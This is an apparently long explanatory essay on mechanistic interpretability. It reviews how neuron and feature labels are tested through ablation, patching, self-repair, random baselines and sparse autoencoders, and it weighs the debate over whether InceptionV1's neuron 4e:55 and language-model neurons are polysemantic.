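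Bolukbasi and colleagues explain the illusion mainly by the geometry of BERT's activations. Each collection of sentences occupies its own region of the activation space, and within a region similar sentences lie close together. The sentences furthest along any direction are therefore likely to be close together, and so similar, even if the direction has no meaning. In another region, the sentences furthest along the same direction will resemble each other in some other way.

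The study also found evidence that some directions keep their meaning across text collections, and it recommends testing labels on several collections. It examined only what activates a neuron, not what the neuron does once active. Different activating patterns may still lead to the same effect, as with the Llama neuron that adds "John" in texts about both password cracking and the Gospels.

### Labels for random networks

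A labelling method should not find signs of learning in a network that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained sparse autoencoders on the normal models and on copies with random weights. For each autoencoder, a language model labelled 100 features, then used the labels to judge whether highlighted tokens activated the features.

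In many settings, the scores for trained and random networks were similar, and in the largest model the curves for the two overlapped. As a control, Heap and colleagues gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared, and the scores fell to about the level of guessing.

The control suggests that the high scores can come from labels that describe regularities in the text, which the network did not have to learn. A random network still processes a word in a consistent way, so an autoencoder can find a feature for "dog" and a language model can label it correctly. The random networks' features did mostly respond to one or a few tokens. In the trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, but the usual scores did not reflect this difference.

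Heap and colleagues saw a larger gap between trained and random networks in the smallest models, and they do not conclude that autoencoders find nothing of interest in trained networks. Earlier researchers had found a clear gap in one-layer transformers. Another group found that autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess-playing networks than from random ones.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model trained and restricted the autoencoder instead. They gave each feature a random direction and let training move it no further than a cosine similarity of 0.8 with the original. The labels of these features scored 0.87, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary autoencoder. On a test of editing facts, the restricted version scored 0.73 and the ordinary one 0.72.

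A similarity of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by 37 degrees, which is more than "slightly" suggests. In a stricter version, Korznikov and colleagues fixed the weights that determine what activates each feature, and the results were worse, with only about 30% of the labels scoring above 0.7. They present this as a criticism of the scores and not of autoencoders in general. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) found that some scores do better, since those based on matching features to annotated concepts fell sharply for untrained autoencoders.

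### Ablation, patching and double dissociation

Predicting a component's activation, even perfectly, would not show that the network uses the component. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that networks can contain information that plays no part in their behaviour. Testing whether the network uses a component requires changing the network.

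In an ablation, researchers replace a component's activation with zero, with its average, or with its value on an unrelated input. If the behaviour changes, it depends on the component, at least under those conditions. The choice of replacement matters because the activation may never be zero in normal use, and the rest of the network may respond to zero in unusual ways.

Activation patching allows a more specific prediction. In an example from *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), researchers run a model on "the capital of Italy is", save a component's activation and insert it while the model processes "the capital of France is". If the model now answers "Rome", the component carries information about the country. The experiment can't identify which components carry the information that the answer should be a city, because that is the same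 in both prompts. A successful swap also shows only that changing a component is sufficient to change the behaviour, not that it is necessary, because changing another component might have the same effect (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024).

The audit of GPT-4's labels also used patching. If a group of neurons represents years, inserting its activations from "The year after 2000 is" into "The year after 2023 is" should make the model answer "2001". On most tasks, groups chosen by their labels did about as well as random groups. Groups chosen because their activations followed the relevant tokens did much better. The audit found no task on which patching a single neuron changed the answer as predicted, and concluded that single neurons are probably the wrong unit.

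That conclusion now looks too general. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) studied how language models judge statements true or false. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, swapping one neuron's activation between a true statement and a matching false one reduced the model's preference for the right answers by 53%.

Researchers also disagree about patching a direction instead of a neuron. In 2023 Makelov and colleagues argued that such a patch can make an unused direction look important, because it can change the output through a route that the network does not normally use. Wu, Geiger and colleagues argued in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) that even intuitively correct explanations count as illusions under Makelov and colleagues' definition. They attributed the practical examples of illusions to the way Makelov and colleagues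 had trained and evaluated their directions.

Double dissociation, a test from neuroscience, requires that ablating component A harms only ability X and ablating component B harms only ability Y. Together, these results are much stronger evidence of separate functions than the first alone, since X may just be more fragile than Y and suffer from almost any damage. Ma and colleagues' retrieval and recall heads in Llama-3.1-8B don't meet this standard. Masking the recall heads mainly damaged recall, but masking the retrieval heads damaged both abilities.

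### Why importance does not reveal function

Hu and colleagues distinguish a component's causal relevance, which means that changing it affects the behaviour, from its causal role, which is what it does to produce the behaviour. Their example is a brain region in zebra finches. Suddenly silencing the region disrupts the bird's singing, so the region seems to be where the song is produced. But after permanent damage to it, the bird soon sings normally again. The sudden silencing had disturbed other circuits that the region connects to. The silencing experiment correctly showed that the region affects singing, but suggested the wrong role.

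In GPT-2 small's indirect-object circuit, the name movers and the S-inhibition heads both help the model answer "Mary", so a drop in performance after an ablation would not distinguish their roles. Testing their labels also requires checking what changes inside the network. Removing the S-inhibition heads should make later heads attend more to "John", while removing the name movers should leave the attention of earlier heads unchanged but reduce the information about "Mary" that reaches the output.

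Hu and colleagues recommend that researchers plan experiments by first stating the operation they think a component performs. Researchers then use it to predict where and when an intervention should have an effect, and which later activations should and should not change. Most automated methods do not meet this standard, because a label such as "related to geography" does not specify an operation.

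### Self-repair

Ablation can also make an important component look unimportant. Imagine a head that adds 2.0 to the score of the right answer. After researchers remove it, later components contribute 1.5 more than before, so the score falls by only 0.5:

total effect = direct effect − compensation = 2.0 − 1.5 = 0.5.

This compensation is known as self-repair. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, observed it in a 7-billion-parameter language model completing factual sentences. When they ablated one attention layer, a later attention layer contributed more to the model's original answer, and some later MLP layers that had been lowering that answer's score lowered it less. For most layers and prompts, the total effect of an ablation was smaller than the layer's direct effect. The developers had trained the model without dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts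 of a network during training and might have taught it to cope with such losses.

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) measured self-repair for single attention heads in Pythia-1B on a million tokens of ordinary text. They found partial self-repair for many heads in later layers, and found the same in models of other sizes and families. The problem is therefore not confined to a few artificial tasks.

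McDougall and colleagues calculated that when GPT-2 small's three name movers are removed, the two negative heads account for 39% of the network's self-repair. These heads have less to suppress after the removal, so their usual function partly offsets the damage. The name "backup name mover" suggests that the network contains spare parts that switch on when something fails, but that interpretation doesn't explain the negative heads' share of the repair.

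Ahmad and colleagues argue that much self-repair works like this. They first identified one or two "core" neurons in each of four language models that carry more than half of the signal about whether a statement is true. Then they changed this signal gradually instead of deleting it. On their scale, λ is 1 in the normal model, 0 when the core neurons no longer distinguish true from false, and −1 when their signal is reversed. The contribution of a later component to the right answer was roughly

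contribution = *own* + γ × λ,

where *own* and γ are fixed numbers for that component. Suppose *own* is 1 and γ is −3. In the normal model the component contributes −2, so it opposes the right answer. With the core signal removed it contributes 1, and with the signal reversed, 4. Someone who compared only the first two numbers might conclude that a backup had switched on. In fact the component follows the same rule throughout, and Ahmad and colleagues call it a counterweight.

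The intermediate steps distinguish the two explanations. The contribution of a backup that switched on at some threshold would stay flat and then jump, while a counterweight's contribution changes along a straight line. Ahmad and colleagues fitted each component's line to its contributions at three values of λ. The lines predicted the contributions at two further values with a typical error of 9% of the component's range. Of the 81 later components they tested, 52 were counterweights and 16 reinforced the core signal. In the other 13, the dependence on the core signal was too weak or uncertain to count.

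The proportions would probably differ elsewhere, since Ahmad and colleagues selected components that raise or lower the scores of words about truth. The straight line also fails once the signal goes well beyond full reversal. But the same rule held for seven of the ten heads they could test in the indirect-object circuit, and all seven were counterweights. If this is right, "backup" is often a misleading label, because it describes what a component does in a damaged network and omits its normal function.

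Researchers can also use self-repair to find components they missed. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, remove a known circuit and then ablate the remaining components to find those that matter more without it. When they added the heads they found to an incomplete version of the indirect-object circuit, their measure of its incompleteness fell from 0.47 to 0.24.

### Networks with known answers

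Nobody knows the correct labels for the components of an ordinary network, so researchers have built networks whose correct labels are known. Tracr, a tool that Lindner and colleagues released in 2023, translates a short program into the weights of a transformer that runs it. Each variable in the program has its own place in the residual stream, so anyone can check a label against the source code.

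InterpBench, a collection that Gupta and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses training instead. The researchers choose a program and assign each of its variables to a component of the network. Suppose the program computes (*a* + *b*) × *c*, and one component is assigned *a* + *b*. For the input 1, 2, 4, the correct output is 12. For 5, 1, 3, the component should hold 6. Training patches that 6 into the first run, where the network should then output 6 × 4 = 24, and any other output increases the loss. Training also penalises the network if components outside the intended circuit affect the output. The weights are less tidy than Tracr's, but the circuit is still known.

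Researchers can also test autoencoders on artificial activations, where the true features are known. Korznikov and colleagues built such activations from 3,200 features, some much more common than others, and trained four kinds of sparse autoencoder on them. All four reproduced the activations fairly well, explaining 71% of the variance. But three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, almost all common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%. A catalogue based on such an autoencoder could have a good overall score and still omit most of the features.

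Failure on an artificial example is more informative than success. A method that can't recover known features in simple data is unlikely to do better in a language model, while success may depend on conditions that ordinary training doesn't provide. Tracr's networks, for example, are small, use variables that a person thought of, and don't need to store several features in overlapping directions. InterpBench's training discourages the kind of outside influence that makes real circuits hard to separate from the rest of a network.

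Tests on small models can miss problems such as self-repair, in which other components compensate when one is removed. Conmy and colleagues tested an automatic circuit-finding tool on a small model compiled to run a known algorithm, and it correctly identified the responsible components. But Sharkey and colleagues note that circuit-finding algorithms struggle with backup and negative heads, which such a model would not be expected to contain. They also warn that research on such small models may favour methods that don't work on the models people most want to understand.

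### What evidence an entry should report

A single score gives readers little idea of which mistakes the testers could have found. For the claim about what activates a component, an entry should give precision and recall, name the text or image datasets used, and explain how the testers sampled from them. It should also give the same figures for a random baseline, such as a network with random weights, because a label score of 0.87 means little if a nearly random autoencoder gets the same score.

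To support a claim about a component's effects, the entry should say what replaced the component's activation, which behaviour the testers measured and how much that behaviour changed. It should give both the direct and total effects, so that readers can see whether other components compensated. If the testers patched in activations from another input, the entry should also say how the two inputs differed, since the result only concerns that difference.

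The entry should also name the most plausible rival label and the test that ruled it out, such as using a picture of a fur coat to distinguish "fur" from "dog bodies". It should list failed tests too, and include an estimate of how much the label leaves unexplained, like the one McDougall and colleagues made for copy suppression.

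## Does each neuron have one job?

A catalogue with one entry per neuron is simplest if every neuron has one job. Many researchers stopped believing that every neuron does, partly because of neuron 55 in layer mixed4e of InceptionV1 (4e:55), which activates on cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. For six years it was the standard example of a polysemantic neuron. In October 2026, one of the researchers who had made it famous concluded that they had misinterpreted it.

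### Why 4e:55 looked like a mixture

Researchers had some evidence that neuron 4e:55 did not detect a property shared by cats and cars. For the curve detectors, feature visualisation had produced only curves, even when researchers set the program to vary the images. For 4e:55, it produced separate images resembling a cat's face, a car and furry legs, according to the online explainer *What are polysemantic neurons?*

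Another version of the explainer, *What are polysemantic neurons*, describes a second check. If a neuron that responds to cats and cars detected "sleekness", for example, it should also respond to snakes and ferrets. Researchers reportedly ran experiments like this and found that such neurons responded only to cats and cars.

The usual explanation was superposition: the network had more features to store than it had neurons, so it stored unrelated ones together. A layer with only two neurons shows how this could work. Suppose it has to store three features, and training gives them directions 120 degrees apart:

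| Feature | Output of neuron 1 | Output of neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sky | −1 | 0 |
| Cat face | 0.5 | 0.87 |
| Car front | 0.5 | −0.87 |

Later neurons can check for a feature by multiplying each output by the number in that feature's row, adding the two products and treating a negative total as zero. If the image contains only a cat face, the totals are

cat face: (0.5 × 0.5) + (0.87 × 0.87) ≈ 1

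car front: (0.5 × 0.5) + (0.87 × −0.87) ≈ −0.5, which becomes 0

sky: (0.5 × −1) + (0.87 × 0) = −0.5, which becomes 0.

The layer stores three features in two neurons without error as long as only one appears at a time. If a cat face and a car front appear together, the outputs add up to 1 and 0, and each of those two features reads as only 0.5. If all three features appear, the outputs cancel to zero and none of them can be read.

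The arrangement therefore works only if the features rarely occur together. If each feature appeared independently in half of all images, two or more would appear together in half of the images. If each appeared independently in one image in 100, this would happen in only about three images in 10,000.

Neuron 1 responds equally to cat faces and car fronts. Looking for a property they share would be pointless, because training could just as well have paired cars with the sky. Such arbitrary pairings made superposition a serious problem for a catalogue of neurons.

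### The toy models of 2022

Anthropic researchers tested the idea in 2022 on toy models, networks small enough to understand completely. A toy model squeezes a list of feature values *x* into a shorter list *h* and then tries to rebuild the original:

*h* = *Wx*

rebuilt *x* = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*h* + *b*).

Here *W* is a table of weights, *W*ᵀ is the same table with its rows and columns swapped, and *b* is a list of constants. Training reduces the squared difference between *x* and the rebuilt version. The researchers could control how rare each feature was by choosing how often it was zero.

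Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* gives a lay account of one experiment with 400 features and 30 neurons. When the features were common, the network stored about 30 of them, one per neuron, and did not store the rest. When the features were rarer, it stored more. Some groups of features formed triangles, with three features sharing two neurons, and others formed pentagons, with five features sharing two neurons.

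So training can produce superposition when features are rare and the network has fewer dimensions than features. It is less clear how far this applies to InceptionV1, because the features in the basic experiments were independent random numbers, with no two more alike than any other two. A network trained on photographs, unlike the toy network, has many similar things to group together.

*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that polysemantic neurons can also form without superposition. Suppose two neurons store only two features, in the directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). The directions are at right angles, so the features don't interfere, but the first neuron responds to both. A polysemantic neuron is therefore only weak evidence for superposition, and evidence against superposition would not be enough to show that each neuron has one job.

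### The V shape

Cammarata had seen the images that activate 4e:55 hundreds of times. Looking at them again, Cammarata asked what one thing they might have in common and within about five seconds thought of a V shape. A cat's pointed face has one, and so does the front of a car seen at an angle.

Other images fit this reading. The neuron also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, according to HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* adds fox faces and V-shaped flames, and reports that round shapes change the neuron's activation in the opposite direction. The neuron does not respond to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell, according to Hindustan Times.

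These examples contradict the earlier report that such neurons respond only to cats and cars. They are also better evidence than a clever description of the original images, because the new label makes predictions about objects that nobody had in mind when they called the neuron a mixture. Still, examples chosen by someone who already has a label in mind are not a systematic test. The V shape also explains cat legs less easily than cat faces.

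Cammarata found more than a hundred neurons in InceptionV1 that each detect a pose shared by cars, dogs and other objects. Nobody seems to have noticed them before. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, quotes the advice Cammarata draws from this, which is to try describing a confusing neuron without listing groups of nouns, such as "cats and cars". A neuron that detects a pose or an outline will seem to respond to a mix of things to anyone who sorts the images that activate it by what they depict.

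### The car circuit and the rebuilt network

The second piece of evidence for superposition in *Zoom In* (2020) was a circuit in which a car detector feeds into a set of neurons that mostly detect dogs. Olah and colleagues thought the network was storing "car" across neurons with other jobs so that later neurons could recover it. According to Cammarata, however, nothing reads the combination back out, which storage would require. Cammarata now regards the circuit as ordinary generalisation and knows of no other published circuit with the right structure to show such storage.

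The original group could interpret almost no neurons in InceptionV1's last layer. Cammarata blames the weak tools of the time and the architecture, which made the late layers overflow. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same model size and training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret.

This is some of the best evidence in the essay because the improved network had the same number of neurons as the original. If a shortage of neurons had forced the original to mix unrelated things, the improved network should have mixed them too. Cammarata also trained versions of the improved network across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller versions had neurons for broader categories, rather than the more arbitrary mixtures that a shortage should produce. For example, a smaller version had one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger version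 had a neuron for each kind.

These results come from the improved network, so they don't establish what the neurons of the original network do. To study the original, Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 with its old architecture and followed the least interpretable neurons through training. Even these seemed to pick up only subjects related to the ones they already responded to.

### From "iy" to "do it yourself"

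Cammarata calls this pattern of growth recursive generalization. A neuron begins with one job and then comes to detect other things, each related to something it already detects. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy". It later came to detect "diy", which contains them, and then "do it yourself", which means the same as "diy" but doesn't contain "iy".

A researcher who saw only the fully trained neuron might find "iy" and "do it yourself" among the texts that activate it and call it polysemantic. The link between them, "diy", might not be among the strongest examples. Cammarata first described the idea in a subsection of *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* in 2021, before having a way to observe neurons developing during training.

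If a neuron develops through recursive generalization, it should respond to the intermediate case before the remote one, so "diy" should activate it earlier in training than "do it yourself" does. Under superposition, a second job could appear with no intermediate case. Researchers can check for this order using copies of the network saved at different points in training.

Even a perfect record of the neuron's growth would leave the catalogue with a problem. Through a series of reasonable steps, the neuron has come to respond to both the spelling "iy" and the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain that spelling. An entry with only "detects 'iy'" would leave out the phrase, and an entry that covered both would need two clauses.

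Cammarata counts a neuron with several related meanings as a single unit and lists those meanings together. That is a sensible rule for writing entries, but it changes the claim from "each neuron has one job" to "a neuron's jobs are related". The weaker claim is still important because someone who knows one of a neuron's related jobs has a reasonable chance of guessing the next, whereas arbitrary jobs would have to be found one by one.

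Some neurons that seem to respond to a mixture of things turn out to respond to just one. Cammarata found a neuron in a frontier language model that mostly activated on "pr", but also on some Bengali text and on web addresses in Base64, which encodes data as letters and digits. The mixture seemed arbitrary until Cammarata decoded the addresses and translated the Bengali, and found "pr" there too. The obvious control would be to test the neuron on Base64 and Bengali without any "pr".

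### What the audits counted

Cammarata audited samples from two language models to estimate how many neurons have one main job. In Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, roughly 90% of neuron poles had one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% were not yet understood. In the much older GPT-2 XL, about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons had one main meaning.

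Many people compared these figures with the result of a 2023 OpenAI project that used GPT-4 to label every neuron in GPT-2 XL. By that project's most generous measure, only 1.7% of neurons were interpretable. Mowshowitz points out that the 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable. They are based on different definitions.

| | 2023 | 2026, GPT-2 XL | 2026, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | Neuron | Neuron | Neuron pole |
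| Examined | All 307,200 | Random sample of 500 | Preliminary sample |
| Question | Does a short GPT-4 label explain over half the variance in activation? | Is there one main meaning? | Is there one main job? |
| Result | 1.7% | About 70% | About 90% |

*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains that the 1.7% is the 5,203 neurons whose labels passed the test in the first column. A neuron with a single clear job would fail that test if GPT-4 described it badly. Cammarata mentions a neuron that seemed to be about the *Titanic* but also had various unrelated activations. Many of these turned out to come just before the word "boat", which the tool had missed because it looked only at the preceding text. A label such as "mentions of the Titanic" would have scored poorly in 2023, and the neuron would have counted as uninterpretable.

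The result also depends on whether an audit counts neurons or their poles. Suppose a neuron's positive pole raises the scores of French words and its negative pole raises the scores of dates. An audit of poles would count two clean items, while an audit of neurons would count one mixed neuron. This makes the 90% for Qwen3-32B hard to compare even with the 70% for GPT-2 XL.

Both GPT-2 XL figures describe the same network, so the gap between them can't come from newer models having neurons with clearer functions. It must come from the better tools and the different question, but nobody has measured how much each contributes. Chance is not a serious worry, because a random sample of 500 would give the 70% figure a margin of error of only about four percentage points.

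### How loose is "one job"?

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind called Cammarata's work interesting but said it did not significantly change the big picture. IBTimes UK reports that Nanda thinks the essay's definition of a neuron with a single meaning is too loose, and that several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. Two people could look at the same activations of the "iy" neuron, for example, and disagree about whether it has a single meaning.

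Cammarata partly accepts the point, conceding in a note that the share of neurons with one job depends on what someone counts as one thing and on how many weak activations they include. For example, a neuron for Donald Trump also responds weakly to MAGA hats and people connected to Trump, and the *Titanic* neuron responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Cammarata argues that the exact share matters less than why a neuron responds to several things, and estimates from small samples that about 97% of neurons are not arbitrary mixtures when only strong activations are counted.

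Cammarata also revised the essay on 30 October. According to HeadTopics, the new version clarifies that 4e:55 does still detect cats and cars, and that the V shape is the feature underlying both. The original made the stronger claim that 4e:55 is a V-shape neuron and not a cat-and-car neuron. A V shape might explain why training led one neuron to detect both cats and cars, even if the trained neuron responds to much more than a V.

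Weak activations are a problem because they can add up. If a neuron has an activation of 5 on 1% of tokens and 0.2 on another 30%, the strong activations contribute 0.01 × 5 = 0.05 to its average output, and the weak ones contribute 0.30 × 0.2 = 0.06. An auditor who looked only at the strong activations would miss more than half of the total.

*Curve Detectors* hand-labelled images from every level of activation, and so could conclude that any secondary function of a curve neuron would have to be rare. No one could do this by hand for every neuron in Qwen3-32B, but auditors could do it for a few dozen chosen at random.

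Nanda's worry about incomplete explanations would apply even if every neuron had one clear job, because neurons act in combination. In an example that Hindustan Times attributes to Nanda, a neuron for pointed objects and one for socks could, when active together, be part of a plan to take over the world. A list of single-neuron labels would include both neurons but would not reveal the plan.

Others were harsher. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work. Hilton's figure doesn't conflict with the audits, because someone could know that 90% of a machine's parts have one job each without knowing what almost any of those jobs are.

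### The companion paper

On 10 November, Goodfire published the technical companion paper that Cammarata had promised. In it, Tigges and colleagues, including Cammarata, study Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a newer model than the one in the main audit. It is a mixture-of-experts model, so it uses only some of its neurons for each token.

Researchers tested the importance of weak activations by removing the weakest 92.2% of activations in a model's expert layers on every run. The model's loss rose by only 2.9%, so weak activations contribute fairly little on average, even if their combined size is large. But an average can hide rare uses that might matter to a safety auditor. If removing weak activations raised the loss by 1 on one token in 10,000 and had no effect elsewhere, the average loss would rise by only 0.0001.

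To count a neuron's jobs, Tigges and colleagues sorted its activations into groups, called modes, according to which earlier and later neurons were involved. Most neurons had either a single mode or one that mattered far more than the others. One neuron, for example, is mainly about Colorado but has a rare mode for tornadoes. (The two words end alike, which may be the link.)

They then had AI agents write descriptions of the neurons and tested these in several ways:

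- A judge model used a description to tell passages that activate the neuron from random text, and was right 95% of the time.
- A simulator predicted the neuron's strong activations token by token. Putting these predictions in place of the real activations undid 73% of the damage from ablating the neuron, out of the most that could be undone.
- A model used the description to write text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

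The simulation result is the most informative because it measures whether the description captures what the rest of the network uses from the neuron. The other two would not reveal that a neuron responds to more than one kind of thing. The label "cats or cars" would easily distinguish images that activate 4e:55 from random photographs, and a good enough drawing of a cat might activate it very strongly.

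Tigges and colleagues are more cautious than the essay's title suggests. They conclude that a neuron's important activations have a small set of functions, and they say that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

The results also depend on which texts the researchers used. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a reply to both Goodfire pieces, testingthewaters (2026) asks what those texts were and suggests trying the descriptions on stranger material, such as gibberish, jailbreak prompts and patterns that a model can learn only from the prompt itself. Safety researchers want to predict what a model will do in unusual situations, so ordinary text may be the least useful material for testing the descriptions.

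### Anthropic's study of what neurons add

Later in November, Shone and Dunlap looked at neurons' outputs in the Anthropic study that described the "John" neuron. They examined the concepts each neuron adds to the residual stream and found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

An MLP neuron always adds the same vector, apart from its size and sign. If that vector contained both "cat" and "car", the neuron would add both every time it was active, and couldn't add them at different times. Checking whether neurons do two jobs "at once" is therefore a meaningful test, and the result is evidence against the kind of mixing in the two-neuron example, at least for concepts that the researchers' tool for reading the vectors can detect. It doesn't rule out a neuron whose two poles have unrelated jobs, because the poles are never active together.

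Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of the network. This makes a label based on output more useful, because the label depends little on which later layer uses the output.

Third, they found that making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. So a neuron can evidently have one job and share it with other neurons.

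### Telling a shared cause from a mixture

Almost any collection of things has some description in common, so finding one does little to prove that a neuron has one job. But a concept can be real even if the observer has never heard of it. A comment on *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives the hypothetical example of someone studying a quantity that goes up when a system gets warmer, and sometimes when two separate gases mix. The observer calls the quantity polysemantic, but a physicist would recognize it as entropy, a single concept.

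A broad label for a neuron should predict how it responds to inputs unlike the ones that suggested the label, and also which inputs will leave it inactive. In physics, "entropy" is a good label because it similarly predicts new cases and excludes others. "Things to do with heat or gases" would cover the same observations, but it would also cover many cases in which entropy doesn't change.

For 4e:55, an experiment could separate the outline of an object from its identity. Researchers would use an image editor to give cats, cars and other objects either a pointed or a rounded outline, while keeping texture, size and position as similar as possible. The possible explanations predict different results:

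| Image | The neuron detects V shapes | It mixes cats and cars | It needs a V shape on a cat or car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointed cat or car | Active | Active | Active |
| Rounded cat or car | Inactive | Active | Inactive |
| Pointed flame, or a V drawn on a blank background | Active | Inactive | Inactive |
| Rounded object of another kind | Inactive | Inactive | Inactive |

The last column fits one reading of the 30 October revision. Real activations would be less tidy, so the researchers should decide in advance how large a difference would count. They should also include cat legs.

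The wiring offers a second test, because a neuron could respond to pointed cats and pointed cars for separate reasons. Let cat(*k*) be the average positive contribution of earlier neuron *k* to 4e:55 on cat images, and car(*k*) its contribution on car images. Then

overlap = Σ min(cat(*k*), car(*k*)) / Σ max(cat(*k*), car(*k*)).

The overlap is 1 if the same earlier neurons contribute the same amounts in both cases, and 0 if no earlier neuron contributes in both. Suppose an outline detector contributes 6 on cats and 5 on cars, a fur detector contributes 1 and 0, and a headlight detector contributes 0 and 2. The overlap is then 5/9, or 0.56. Most of the input comes from the outline detector, so ablating it should weaken the response to both cats and cars. If 4e:55 is a mixture, the overlap should be near zero, and it should be possible to remove the response to cats while leaving the response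 to cars intact.

In an audit of thousands of neurons, researchers could measure how readily the auditor assigns a single job to a neuron that has more than one. They would take pairs of neurons with well-tested, unrelated jobs, add each pair's activations together to make an artificial mixed neuron, and include these in the sample without telling the auditor. Random directions, which Tigges and colleagues used as a baseline, are less suitable because nobody knows their correct descriptions.

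If the auditor accepts every real single-job neuron, and also accepts a share *q* of the mixtures, then

reported share = *t* + *q*(1 − *t*),

where *t* is the true share of neurons with one job. With a reported share of 90% and *q* = 0.5, the true share would be 80%. With *q* = 0.8, it would be only 50%. The annotators in the BERT study found patterns in 82% of random directions, so a value of 0.8 is not absurd, although they saw only ten sentences for each direction and a careful auditor would see far more.

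## Would features or pieces of the weights make better entries?

Even if nearly every neuron has one main job, a list of neurons could be awkward to use. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make a model get one fact wrong, so a reader looking up that fact would need to find all of them. Features and pieces of the weights are two attempts to give something like this fact a single entry. But researchers have to extract them with a second round of training, and the results depend on their choices.

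### How an autoencoder produces its list

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, studied a transformer with a single layer and 512 MLP neurons. One of the neurons responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The researchers collected 8 billion samples of the layer's activations and trained sparse autoencoders to rewrite each sample as

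*x* ≈ *b* + Σ *f*(*i*) × *d*(*i*),

where *x* is the list of 512 activations, *d*(*i*) is the direction of feature *i*, with length 1, *f*(*i*) is how active that feature is (zero or more), and *b* is a constant. Training minimises

loss = (squared difference between *x* and the rewritten version) + λ × Σ *f*(*i*).

The autoencoder's training loss has two terms, the reconstruction error and a penalty that encourages sparsity. Without the penalty, the autoencoder could activate thousands of features at once, and none of them would need to represent anything. Neither term involves a feature's effect on the model's output, so Bricken and colleagues could use those effects as a separate check on the features.

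Towards Monosemanticity describes an earlier attempt to train a network whose neurons each responded to only one thing. Forcing very few neurons to be active at a time, even just one, still produced polysemantic neurons. A small calculation shows why. Suppose a text contains four equally common situations, A, B, C and D, each followed by its own token, and the network has one neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron is on only for A, the network predicts A's token perfectly but has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time, so its average loss is ¾ × ln 3 ≈ 0.82. If the neuron is on for both A and B, the network always guesses between two tokens, and its loss is ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Training therefore favours the mixed neuron, although the calculation doesn't show how common such neurons are.

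The 2023 lists had between 512 and 131,072 features, and Bricken and colleagues examined one with 4,096 most closely. In 2024 Anthropic extended the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, and OpenAI extended it to GPT-4. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) note in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* that Anthropic's larger lists included features for particular chemical elements that a smaller list lacked.

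OpenAI's autoencoder listed 16 million features for one place in GPT-4 and still left a lot out. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) reports that when the autoencoder's version replaced the real activations, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of the computing power.

### Longer lists are not just more detailed

Some differences between a short list and a long one are harmless. One of the 2023 lists had a single feature for Base64 text, while a larger list had three, for letters, digits and encoded ordinary text. If this kind of difference, called feature splitting, were the only one, readers could simply choose the level of detail that suited their purpose.

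The sparsity penalty causes other, more troublesome differences. Leask and colleagues use the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. Six features, two active at a time, would describe every combination. Suppose "blue" and "square" are directions at right angles, and a blue square has an activation of 1 along each. The penalty is proportional to 1 + 1 = 2. An autoencoder with room for more features can instead learn a "blue square" feature that points halfway between the two directions. That feature needs an activation of √2 ≈ 1.41 to rebuild the activations exactly, so the penalty falls by about 30%. Training therefore favours nine features for the combinations over six for the colours and shapes, although the longer list contains no new information.

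Lowering the penalty in a similar way can leave gaps in a general feature. Chanin and colleagues described this effect, called feature absorption, in 2024. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) gives the example of a list with one feature for words that start with L and another for the word "lion". If the "lion" feature's direction already includes the first-letter information, the general feature can stay off for "lion", which lowers the penalty. The label "starts with L" would then look right on most words but fail on "lion", and nothing about the word would explain the exception.

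Leask and colleagues compared lists of different sizes by moving features between them, a method they call stitching. They trained eight autoencoders on the residual stream of GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 features, and added features from a larger list to a smaller one. A feature that improved the reconstruction carried information missing from the smaller list, while one that made it worse repeated information already there. Both kinds were common. Some features in the larger lists represented things that were entirely absent from the smaller ones, and others resembled several of the smaller list's features at once, as a feature for "blue square" would resemble separate features for "blue" and "square".

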